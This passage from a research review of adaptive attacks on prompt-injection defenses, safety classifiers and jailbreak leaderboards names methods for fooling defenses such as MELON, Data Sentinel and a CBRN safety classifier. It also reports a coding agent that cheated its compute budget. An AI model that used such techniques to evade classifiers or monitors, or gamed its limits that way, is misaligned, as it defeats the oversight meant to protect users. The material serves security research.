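The team tested eight of the other ten defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email to complete a user's task. An injection succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

Seven of the eight defenses can be added to any model. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters that look for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows how often the agent completed the user's task when there was no attack.

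| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

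PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely on Gemini, but the search still succeeded in most scenarios. PIGuard resisted the search best, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses, since GPT-5 Mini with no defense resisted the search better than Gemini did with any defense except PIGuard.

The eighth defense, Meta-SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. They had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%.

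With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker model had no information about how the defense worked. With that information, the attacker model wrote injections that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The team used reinforcement learning against the remaining two defenses, StruQ and Data Sentinel. Data Sentinel tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text. The attacker got around it by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The model then performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

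### People against the search

The search succeeded on 69% of the 29 scenarios that it and the participants both attempted, and at least one participant succeeded on every one. The participants had an advantage as a group, because hundreds of people could try the same scenario, while the search ran only once on each. Individuals didn't consistently beat the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

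*IH-Challenge* (2026) gives an idea of how much adding attackers helps. In the study, 127 paid remote workers tried to make GPT-5 Mini break its instructions. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks, and on 11.7% after the model had extra robustness training. The number of tasks suggests that each was one worker's attempt at one type of challenge. If 17 workers, the usual number per challenge, each had an independent 11.7% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time.

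Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. In the competition, 9.3% of submissions worked on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.8% worked on the same model with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

### Does text beat gradients?

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and advise evaluators to attack in text space, with methods that write and revise prompts directly. They say gradient attacks are brittle because of the step from embeddings back to tokens. Their experiments hardly test this advice. They used GCG on one defense, reinforcement learning on four, and the search and human participants on the other eight. RPO is the only defense on which they tried both gradients and another method, and there GCG came within two percentage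 points of the best result.

It made sense to choose attacks to suit each defense. Nobody outside Google can compute gradients for Gemini, and one successful attack is enough to break a defense. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) found that no single strategy would have broken all the image-classifier defenses it studied. But because the attacks were chosen separately for each defense, the results can't be used to rank them. The team could have run GCG on Meta-SecAlign, since its weights are public.

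Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Learning to Inject*. They attacked two undefended open models on AgentDojo and wrote their own version of the search because its code was not public. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain injected instruction | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| GCG | 23.0 | 20.2 |
| Random search | 30.0 | 26.3 |
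| TAP | 36.6 | – |
| Evolutionary search, after Nasr and colleagues | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 42.5 | 35.0 |

GCG did worse than every other optimizer, although it was the only one that used gradients. The figures for GCG and TAP come from an earlier master's thesis, and the gap between GCG and random search could be due to chance. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr attribute GCG's poor result partly to its objective, which was designed to make a model begin by agreeing, whereas these attacks need a particular tool call with the right details. A version of GCG that targeted the tool call would be a fairer test of gradients.

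Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained two versions of Llama 3.1 to resist prompt injection. On the weaker version, GCG succeeded 8.7% of the time and the evolutionary search 29.2%. On the stronger one, the rates were 5.8% and 12.3%. GCG ranked the two models in the same order as the evolutionary search but made the weaker one look much safer than it was. These were separate tests, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

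Gradients may be more useful when a defense reads the model's activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks by Bailey and colleagues that use gradients to seek both a harmful reply and activations that look like those of a harmless request. A text attacker who sees only replies can't optimize the activations directly. Coding agents have also designed stronger gradient attacks since the twelve-defense study, so results for the 2023 version of GCG may understate how effective gradient attacks can be.

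On the whole, the evidence supports the advice for prompt injection, where several text attacks beat GCG. For jailbreaks, the study itself has results for only one defense, against which text attacks and GCG performed about equally well.

### The defenders reply

SecPO was built by a team that included two of Meta-SecAlign's developers and Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search in the twelve-defense study. They accept that adaptive attacks break Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They attribute this to its training, which used weak, fixed injections and a loss that kept the model close to the insecure original. SecPO changes the loss and trains on injections that PAIR has improved over 240 attempts.

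Chen, Peng and colleagues then rebuilt the search and ran it on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts each. On Qwen3.6-27B, it succeeded on 81.3% of scenarios with no defense, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign's training and 8.8% with the new training (seven scenarios, 95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). The average cost of a successful attack was $5.92 with Meta-SecAlign and $34.90 with the new training. In the attacks that still worked, the injected text often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task.

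They chose PAIR for training partly because even the fastest gradient attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. Their 19,157 examples would have taken about 320 GPU-hours. Their full training run on Llama 3.1 took 288 GPU-hours, so gradient attacks would have required a lot of compute but would still have been feasible.

Newer commercial models have also become harder to attack, though unevenly. The conference version of the twelve-defense study reports 86% success on GPT-5.2 and 100% on Gemini 3 Pro. The rebuilt search succeeded on 11.3% of scenarios with GPT-5.5 and 90.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of OpenAI's improvement may come from reasoning, which was off for GPT-5.2 and on for GPT-5.5. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that none of four adaptive attackers succeeded on more than 6.2% of scenarios with Claude Haiku 5.5, but it used different attackers and budgets.

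He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the twelve defenses with six black-box attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the best attack's average success rate across the defenses and the undefended model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below the rates in the original study. The increase may be overstated, because the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability.

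A defense can also withstand one adaptive attack and fail against another. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 94.0% of examples against Meta-SecAlign but only 9.0% against its own defense. When Chen, Peng and colleagues ran the evolutionary search on SecOPD, it succeeded on 86.7%. The search had 800 attempts per example and the trained attacker had ten, which may explain much of the difference. Trained attackers can also do better than search. *PISmith* (2026) found that three search methods averaged 11% to 21% success against an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, while a trained attacker averaged 87% with a single try.

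Some defenses do not rely on the model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before delivering it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This approach works when the developer knows exactly what the model must not reveal, which is seldom true of jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defenses, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks on these defenses could not succeed in most of the study's scenarios.

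### What a near-zero result against GCG is worth

In its developers' tests, Data Sentinel missed almost no GCG attacks. R2D2 and SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, also resisted GCG. A different kind of attacker later broke each defense or its successor.

GCG's failure against a defended model is evidence that the defense works only if GCG would have succeeded without it. On Qwen3-4B with no defense, GCG failed on 77% of AgentDojo scenarios. A paper that reports a 2% attack success rate for a defended model therefore also needs to give the rate without the defense, and to show that the attacker tried to counter the defense.

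Chen, Peng and colleagues exclude gradient attacks from their main threat model because they assume that attackers lack the weights and that perplexity filters easily catch unreadable strings. The second assumption holds for unmodified GCG, but Boreiko and colleagues adapted GCG to get past their perplexity filter, and it kept most of its success.

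## AI agents that write better gradient attacks

Nasr and colleagues called gradient attacks unreliable after running GCG as published in 2023, so their verdict may apply to that optimizer rather than to gradients in general. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) looked for better optimizers by giving coding agents more than 30 published attack algorithms, a scoring script and a fixed compute budget, and letting them repeatedly rewrite the code. Panfilov also led the 2025 study in which language models wrote jailbreak prompts themselves, whereas the agents in *Claudini* write optimization algorithms that search for the suffix.

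In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defenses for image classifiers by hand and concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that searched through combinations of known techniques and matched or beat some handmade attacks. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) built attack programs from basic mathematical operations, for attackers who see only a classifier's decisions. Both tools could use only the building blocks their developers had supplied, whereas a coding agent can write any program.

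### The loop

The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It started with the code and results of 33 published attacks. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new optimizer, ran it on a GPU under the fixed budget, and checked the average loss. The new optimizer then became part of the library. People could step in if the agent cheated or got stuck, but otherwise the loop ran by itself.

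A run used five data-center GPUs and an ordinary subscription costing between $20 and $200. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, an experiment took about 19 minutes, so 100 took about 32 hours.

### Breaking a safety classifier

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that decides whether a message is safe under a given safety policy. A provider can use it to filter what reaches a chatbot. The attack added 30 tokens to a harmful request and aimed to make the classifier skip its reasoning and approve the message. Scoring the attack doesn't require a judge, because the classifier either approves the message or doesn't.

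The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request with a small budget. The team then tested them on 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack. The best versions from two independent runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 48% (19 of 40 requests) for the best published attack.

That attack was Li, Guo and colleagues' method with the corrected gradient. The study calls it I-GCG, but Jia and colleagues use that name for a different variant.

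A gap of 13 requests is too large to be due to chance. The 80% is probably slightly too high, because the team chose each run's version by its success on those same 40 requests, but they also chose the best published attack that way, from 33. An appendix gives the 75% version a success rate of 40%, a figure that appears to be left over from an earlier test.

On the one training request, the published attack reached a loss of 0.02, lower than the best agent-written version's 0.13. On the held-out requests, the published attack averaged 0.91 and the agent-written version averaged 0.23, so a single request is evidently a poor basis for ranking optimizers.

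### From random tokens to a defended model

For the second experiment, the team removed everything specific to safety. The agent had to write algorithms that find 15 tokens that make a model output ten random tokens from its vocabulary. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss has to come from good optimization, with one exception. A suffix that prompts the model to repeat the target also works, but only GPT-5.5 discovered this shortcut. The agent ran 100 experiments, first on Qwen2.5-7B, then Llama 2, then Gemma-7B, switching models when progress stalled.

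Panfilov and colleagues then used the resulting algorithms for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, a model on which the agent had not developed or tested them. With 10¹⁸ FLOPs per attack, the best agent-written algorithm succeeded on all 50 instructions, compared with 41 (82%) for the best published algorithm after tuning.

The task was easier than a real attack in two ways. The injected text only had to make the model print one harmless word. The optimizer also fed tokens to the model directly, and a suffix did not have to split back into the same tokens when written out as text. An attacker who plants text on a web page can't control how the model's software splits it into tokens, so some of these suffixes might fail in practice.

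### Tuning numbers and rewriting code

To check whether the agent had only found better settings for old methods, the team ran Optuna, a standard program for tuning numerical settings, on 25 of the published attacks. Optuna got 100 trials per attack on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent beat Optuna's best result on its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss ten times lower. Optuna's loss on its training targets kept falling after its loss on held-out targets had stalled, which suggests that it was fitting the settings to its few training targets.

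The agent had worked on three models and Optuna on one, so the fairest comparison is on Qwen. On held-out targets for that model, the agent's version 82 reached a loss of 0.27, compared with 2.24 for the best attack tuned by Optuna.

Unlike Optuna, which can change only the numbers within one method, the agent could combine methods. Its version 63, which also succeeded on every Meta-SecAlign example, combines two published methods: ADC and Li, Guo and colleagues' corrected gradient, which gives more weight to the skip connections. ADC fills each slot of the suffix with a mixture of token embeddings, such as 60% of one and 40% of another. Gradient descent can adjust these percentages in small steps, where the gradient's predictions are reliable, and ADC gradually narrows each mixture toward a single token.

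On Qwen, ADC alone reached a loss of 8.62, or 5.24 after tuning. GCG with the corrected gradient reached 4.05, and version 63 reached 0.41. In a separate run, an agent based on Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same combination with different settings.

### How much was new

Most of the progress Panfilov and colleagues report came from recombining known parts and adjusting settings, and they report no fundamentally new algorithm. In one run against the safety classifier, the agent tried MAC's momentum and TAO-Attack's ranking rule separately, and each gave a loss of about 4.2. Merging them lowered the loss to 1.84, and gradually reducing the randomness in token selection lowered it further to 1.19.

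Most of the more original ideas were ways to get the search unstuck. The version that reached 80% builds on GCG and tests combinations of the best swaps after each step. At regular intervals, it also randomly replaces a few tokens in its best suffix and searches again from there.

The agent also began to cheat late in the same run. It first tried many random starting points and hard-coded the best one, which cut the loss to 0.60. It then started each new attack from the suffix the previous one had produced, which in effect used many times the allowed compute, and the loss fell to 0.03. The team excluded these versions from its results.

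To see how much the agents relied on earlier research, the team repeated the random-token experiment on Qwen with only GCG in the library, though the agents could still use the internet. Claude's best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's from 1.06 to 6.03. Claude went online, found a published method for speeding up GCG, and downloaded a small model to run it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. Both agents did worse than Optuna, whose best loss was 1.41. These are single runs, so luck may explain some of the differences, but probably not one as large as 0.12 to 2.12.

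Newer agents show a similar pattern in other fields. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) tested four agents, including one based on GPT-6 Astra, on problems such as scheduling. The agents were effective at improving existing algorithms but had difficulty building complex, high-performing ones from scratch.

### The same budget with and without gradients

An appendix to *Claudini* compares the published attacks on random targets, using 10¹⁷ FLOPs for each attack. The table gives the average loss per target token for a selection of them. Attacks marked "tuned" were tuned with Optuna. The average covers five models, including two that the agent had never worked on, one of which is Llama 3.

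| Attack | Gradients | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 | Llama 3 8B | Average, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's version 82 | Yes | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Li, Guo and colleagues, tuned | Yes | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| GCG, tuned | Yes | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| TAO-Attack | Yes | 5.16 | 3.84 | 2.88 | 3.26 |
| GCG | Yes | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | 11.67 | 7.55 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
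| LLS, a genetic algorithm | No | 10.76 | 8.66 | 8.43 | 10.51 |
| PEZ | Yes | 11.98 | 10.86 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| Random search | No | 12.03 | 9.82 | 9.62 | 12.33 |
| BEAST | No | 12.74 | 11.34 | 10.94 | 13.58 |
| Best-of-N | No | 15.39 | 13.59 | 12.42 | 15.73 |
| COLD-Attack | Yes | 18.11 | 14.61 | 13.08 | 17.77 |

If Llama 2 assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, the loss would be ln 32,000, or about 10.4. Random search did only slightly better. GCG's loss of 4.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.6% per target token, and version 82's loss of 0.27 on Qwen corresponds to 76%. The budget allows almost 300,000 forward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model on 25 tokens, so random search didn't fail for lack of attempts.

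Of the 33 published attacks in the full table, 21 gradient-based attacks beat the best gradient-free one and seven did worse, so using gradients doesn't help if the optimizer uses them badly.

The comparison puts the gradient-free attacks at a disadvantage, however. Random search ran without its handwritten template and ready-made starting suffix, and had to produce ten tokens instead of one agreeable word. Best-of-N kept little more than its random edits, and used the loss instead of a judge. BEAST favors likely tokens, which helps little in producing random ones. Panfilov and colleagues warn that an attack can rank low here and still work well as a jailbreak. Judging by the averages, these three attacks also ranked too low to be among the 25 that Optuna tuned.

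In the matched test in *May I have your Attention?*, GCG did no better with its gradient than with a random shortlist. These results seem to conflict with that finding, but that test had a one-word target. The gradient probably helps more when a suffix has to produce ten arbitrary tokens, because helpful swaps are likely much rarer. The table doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, because it doesn't include GCG with a random shortlist. Random search also differs from GCG in that it tests one change at a time, while GCG picks the best of 512.

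### The gradient or the optimizer

Earlier conclusions about gradient attacks depended heavily on the optimizer. GCG and version 82 both use gradients of the same loss, but GCG reaches an average loss of 4.43 and version 82 reaches 1.85. Tuning alone lowered GCG's loss to 3.26, about the same as the best of its untuned successors. Some published improvements on GCG may therefore be no larger than the gains from tuning it, so Panfilov and colleagues want new attacks compared with tuned baselines.

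The agent's advantage doesn't hold on every model. On Llama 2, version 82 did worse than plain GCG, and tuned GCG had the lowest loss of any attack in the full table. The agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. Version 82 did much better on Llama 3, and Meta-SecAlign is a fine-tuned Llama 3.3, which may be part of the reason the agent's work carried over to it so well.

### Rewriting the attack for a new defense

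Several of the same researchers later used the loop to test their own defense. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small set of weights that control how much each attention head reads from text marked as untrusted. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the Kimi agent's attack and asked it to break a defended version of gpt-oss-20b. It wrote 50 new versions of the attack and tested each on six AgentDojo scenarios, with 10¹⁷ FLOPs per scenario. The attack had to make the defended model call a particular tool with the right details. This time, the team converted every suffix to text and back to tokens before counting a success.

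The version with the lowest loss, 0.245, failed on all six scenarios, while version 38, with a loss of 0.344, succeeded on three. The average loss can be low even when one target token is unlikely. If 29 of 30 target tokens are certain and the last has a probability of 10%, the average loss is 0.08, but the model will probably write a different token there and break the call. If all 30 have a probability of 75%, the average loss is 0.29, but a model that always picks the most likely token produces the whole call.

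Shilov and colleagues then attacked 100 goals from InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, and compared the results with those of RL-Hammer, a black-box attack that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The table gives success rates in percent on gpt-oss-20b. A dash marks a figure missing from the paper.

| Attack | No defense | SecAlign training | Heads of Security |
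|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer, best attacker | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| Kimi agent's attack, unchanged | 31 | – | 2 |
| Version 38 | 95 | 100 | 90 |

The rewritten attack did much better against the new defense, and its success rate on the undefended model tripled. Much of the gain must therefore have come from better optimization of tool calls rather than from adapting to the defense.

The last column is the strongest evidence in this literature that gradients can succeed where a text attack fails. When the RL-Hammer attacker trained directly against the new defense, only 3.2% of its training attempts succeeded, which gave it little to learn from. A gradient attack can use the loss to measure progress even while every attempt fails. But the comparison favors version 38, which ran a separate search for each goal and counted as successful if any suffix it found during the search worked, while RL-Hammer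 wrote one injection per goal. Counting only version 38's final suffix lowers its success rate from 90% to 84%. RL-Hammer also reached 36% when the defended model reasoned less before acting.

Against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, however, version 38 succeeded on only six of 20 AgentDojo scenarios, with 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for each, five times the budget that had produced 100% success in the one-word test. Nasr and colleagues' text search had succeeded on 96% of AgentDojo scenarios against the same model. The scenarios differed, and GPT-5.6 Sol had developed version 38 on another model, but the wide gap suggests that gradient attacks still work poorly on large models and long targets.

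### Agents that write gradient-free attacks

Coding agents can improve black-box attacks too. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), Claude Code edited a program that generates jailbreak prompts, ran it, and kept each change only if it raised a score combining the attack success rate with measures of variety and coverage. In the last 13 of 30 rounds against GPT-4.1, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. As in *Claudini*, changing the code achieved much more than tuning its settings. Producing two sets of 200 prompts cost $116 and took about 15 hours, with no GPUs.

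*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to attacking coding agents. Its attacking agent has to state why an attack should work before trying it, and it keeps explanations that repeated tests confirm. With one attempt per held-out task, the resulting attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for AutoRISE, the best of the five other automated methods. However, the attacks that came with the benchmarks averaged 37.0% without any search, so the gain over them was only ten percentage points.

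Other teams have used agents in similar ways. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a DeepSeek model writes attack strategies as Python code and tests them on Claude Code. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), Claude Code wrote its own implementations of a black-box jailbreak. They worked at least as well as the researchers' version, and the agent never refused the task.

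It is still unclear whether agents could improve gradient-free search as much as they improved gradient attacks. Free rewriting raised AutoRISE's success rate on GPT-4.1 by 33 percentage points, but that gain can't be compared with a loss on random tokens. The agents in *Claudini* had random search, BEAST and Best-of-N in their library and still built their best attacks on gradients. They may have done so because gradient attacks held the top 21 places on the leaderboard they started with. Running the same loop with backward passes forbidden would show how well an attacker who sees only the loss could do.

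## Attacking commercial models through their public interfaces

The agents in *Claudini* could use gradients against GPT-OSS-Safeguard because OpenAI had published the model's weights. The classifiers that guard the leading commercial models are private, so outsiders can only send requests, pay for each one and see what comes back.

### What a classifier hides from the attacker

Anthropic's published safety classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, check the user's request, the reply or both, and stop the exchange if they detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

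When a classifier blocks a request, the attacker gets neither the refusal text that PAIR learns from nor the token probabilities that guide random search. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that users see a notice when Fable 5 blocks a request, and that the request then goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. A change that lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.6 is progress, but the attacker gets the same notice as before. Search methods that keep helpful changes and drop the rest therefore can't tell which changes helped until a request gets through.

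The prompt also has to work on the model behind the classifier. If 1% of an attacker's prompts pass the classifier and, independently, 1% would get a harmful answer from the model, only one in 10,000 does both. The two requirements may also conflict, because a disguise that confuses the classifier can confuse the model too. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions disguised with two attacks that had worked on an earlier system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

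Classifiers can compensate for a model that rarely refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biosecurity test consisting of requests for help evading screening. An early version of the model rarely refused with the classifiers turned off, but always refused with OpenAI's full safeguards. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The test used plain requests, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers or the model's own refusals would resist a jailbreak.

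### People against Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025, people spent about 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers and found one universal jailbreak. At $50 an hour, that work would cost about $185,000, though a skilled attacker might need far less time.

The first system had one classifier for requests and another for replies, which checked each reply without the request. Attackers got past them by scattering a harmful request through harmless text or by having the model answer in coded language. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the conversation that led to it. To save computation, they then put a smaller classifier in front, which checks all traffic and passes about 10% to the larger one.

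Paid participants tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. A high-risk jailbreak had to get the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and a universal one had to get it to answer all eight. The table shows what the participants found.

| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries per high-risk jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks |
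|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |

The exchange classifier appears to be twice as hard to break as the older design, but the evidence is weak because there were only two successes against it. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in the new one's favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

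Participants reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the older design. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These figures leave out everyone who tried and failed, so an attacker starting today should expect to spend longer.

The paid bounty program found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with a lot of effort and some automated tools. A bounty program may find nothing because it didn't attract the right people.

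The final version adds probes that read the activations the guarded model has already computed. It uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak. That alone is weak evidence of progress, because at a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would find none in 1,700 hours 63% of the time. Stronger evidence is that participants found high-risk jailbreaks at a lower rate than on any of the other systems, and that even the quickest took longer to find.

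All of the researchers work at Anthropic, so tests by outsiders are a useful check.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, compared the leading models of four companies in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-plays, text encodings and false claims of authority. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

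The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for specific technical information with few harmless uses, and the other half stated a harmful purpose. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. The remaining combinations had to work on at least half of another 24 requests before the team ran them on all 72. This saves a lot of money and rarely drops an effective combination, since one that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing the first check.

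| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The test found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI.

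On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert mostly reused a small set of techniques that had worked before, without tuning them to any of the models. As with handwritten templates, the cost figures don't include the expert's prior experience.

### How the cost estimates work

An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be sure that it's reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated costs for an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on 103 in total. They chose 103 so that a jailbreak with a true success rate of 85% would have an 80% chance of proving itself better than 75%. Leaving aside a correction for near-duplicates, the estimate is

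cost ≈ price per query × (8 + 95 × share passing the first check) × combinations tried per universal jailbreak

If 10% of combinations pass the first check and one in 50 is universal, the attacker needs 17.5 queries per combination and 875 in all, which costs $87.50 at ten cents a query.

The estimated costs for Grok 4.5 range from $102 for the chemical domain to $206 for cyberattacks, and those for Gemini 3.1 Pro range from $307 to $581. If the attacker skipped the first check and ran all 103 queries on every combination, the median cost across domains would rise from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini.

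The team gives a lower limit of $14,200 where random search found nothing, which includes every domain for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The limit is based on a statistical bound: zero successes in 1,000 tries imply, with 95% confidence, a true rate below about three in 1,000. But the dollar amount is hard to take literally because it is the same for all four models, although providers charge different prices. It also stays the same when the attacker skips the first check, which should take several times as many queries. The figure safely supports only the conclusion that a universal jailbreak of this kind would cost far more on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than on the others.

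### What the leaderboard can miss

Random search found no universal jailbreak for the biological domain on any of the four models, including the two it jailbroke in other domains. The judge's errors may partly explain this. On 600 human-labeled replies, it counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If it also missed a third of the replies to a strong jailbreak, one that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must sometimes be lower, because expert combinations passed the threshold in biology ten times on the earlier Grok 4.3.

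The judge's misses are unlikely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. In the same check, people read 200 randomly chosen replies from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after resolving disagreements, found no successful jailbreaks.

The judge also didn't check whether the answers were correct. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, Opus 4 lost much of its accuracy when jailbroken, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this loss disappears as models become more capable.

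More seriously, the leaderboard includes only attacks that were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that adjust a prompt to the target's responses, from GCG to black-box search, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed prompts yield no further gains. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break in July, but much weaker evidence that the other two models were hard to break.

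Skilled attackers with more time have succeeded in jailbreaking these models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Xander Davies reported a 100% success rate in jailbreaking frontier models, although better safeguards had made the work much harder. His team had been testing models with most of the leading developers for two years.

Single harmful answers are also much easier to get than universal jailbreaks, as ReCode's results on GPT-5 and the 2026 red-team study of Fable 5 showed. The requests in those studies covered a wider range of harms, many of which the weapons classifiers probably don't screen for.

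### A narrow jailbreak of Fable 5

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what it gets the model to do. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

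Anthropic tested other models and found that much weaker ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It describes the affected tasks as routine defensive work that the classifiers block only as a precaution. It also says nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30.

The company has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they help an attacker beyond what existing tools offer, how many harmful tasks they enable, how much effort each use takes, and how easily others could obtain them. Attack success rate measures none of these well. For example, a jailbreak that succeeds 90% of the time on questions any search engine could answer would score low on the first criterion.

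### The models of November 2026

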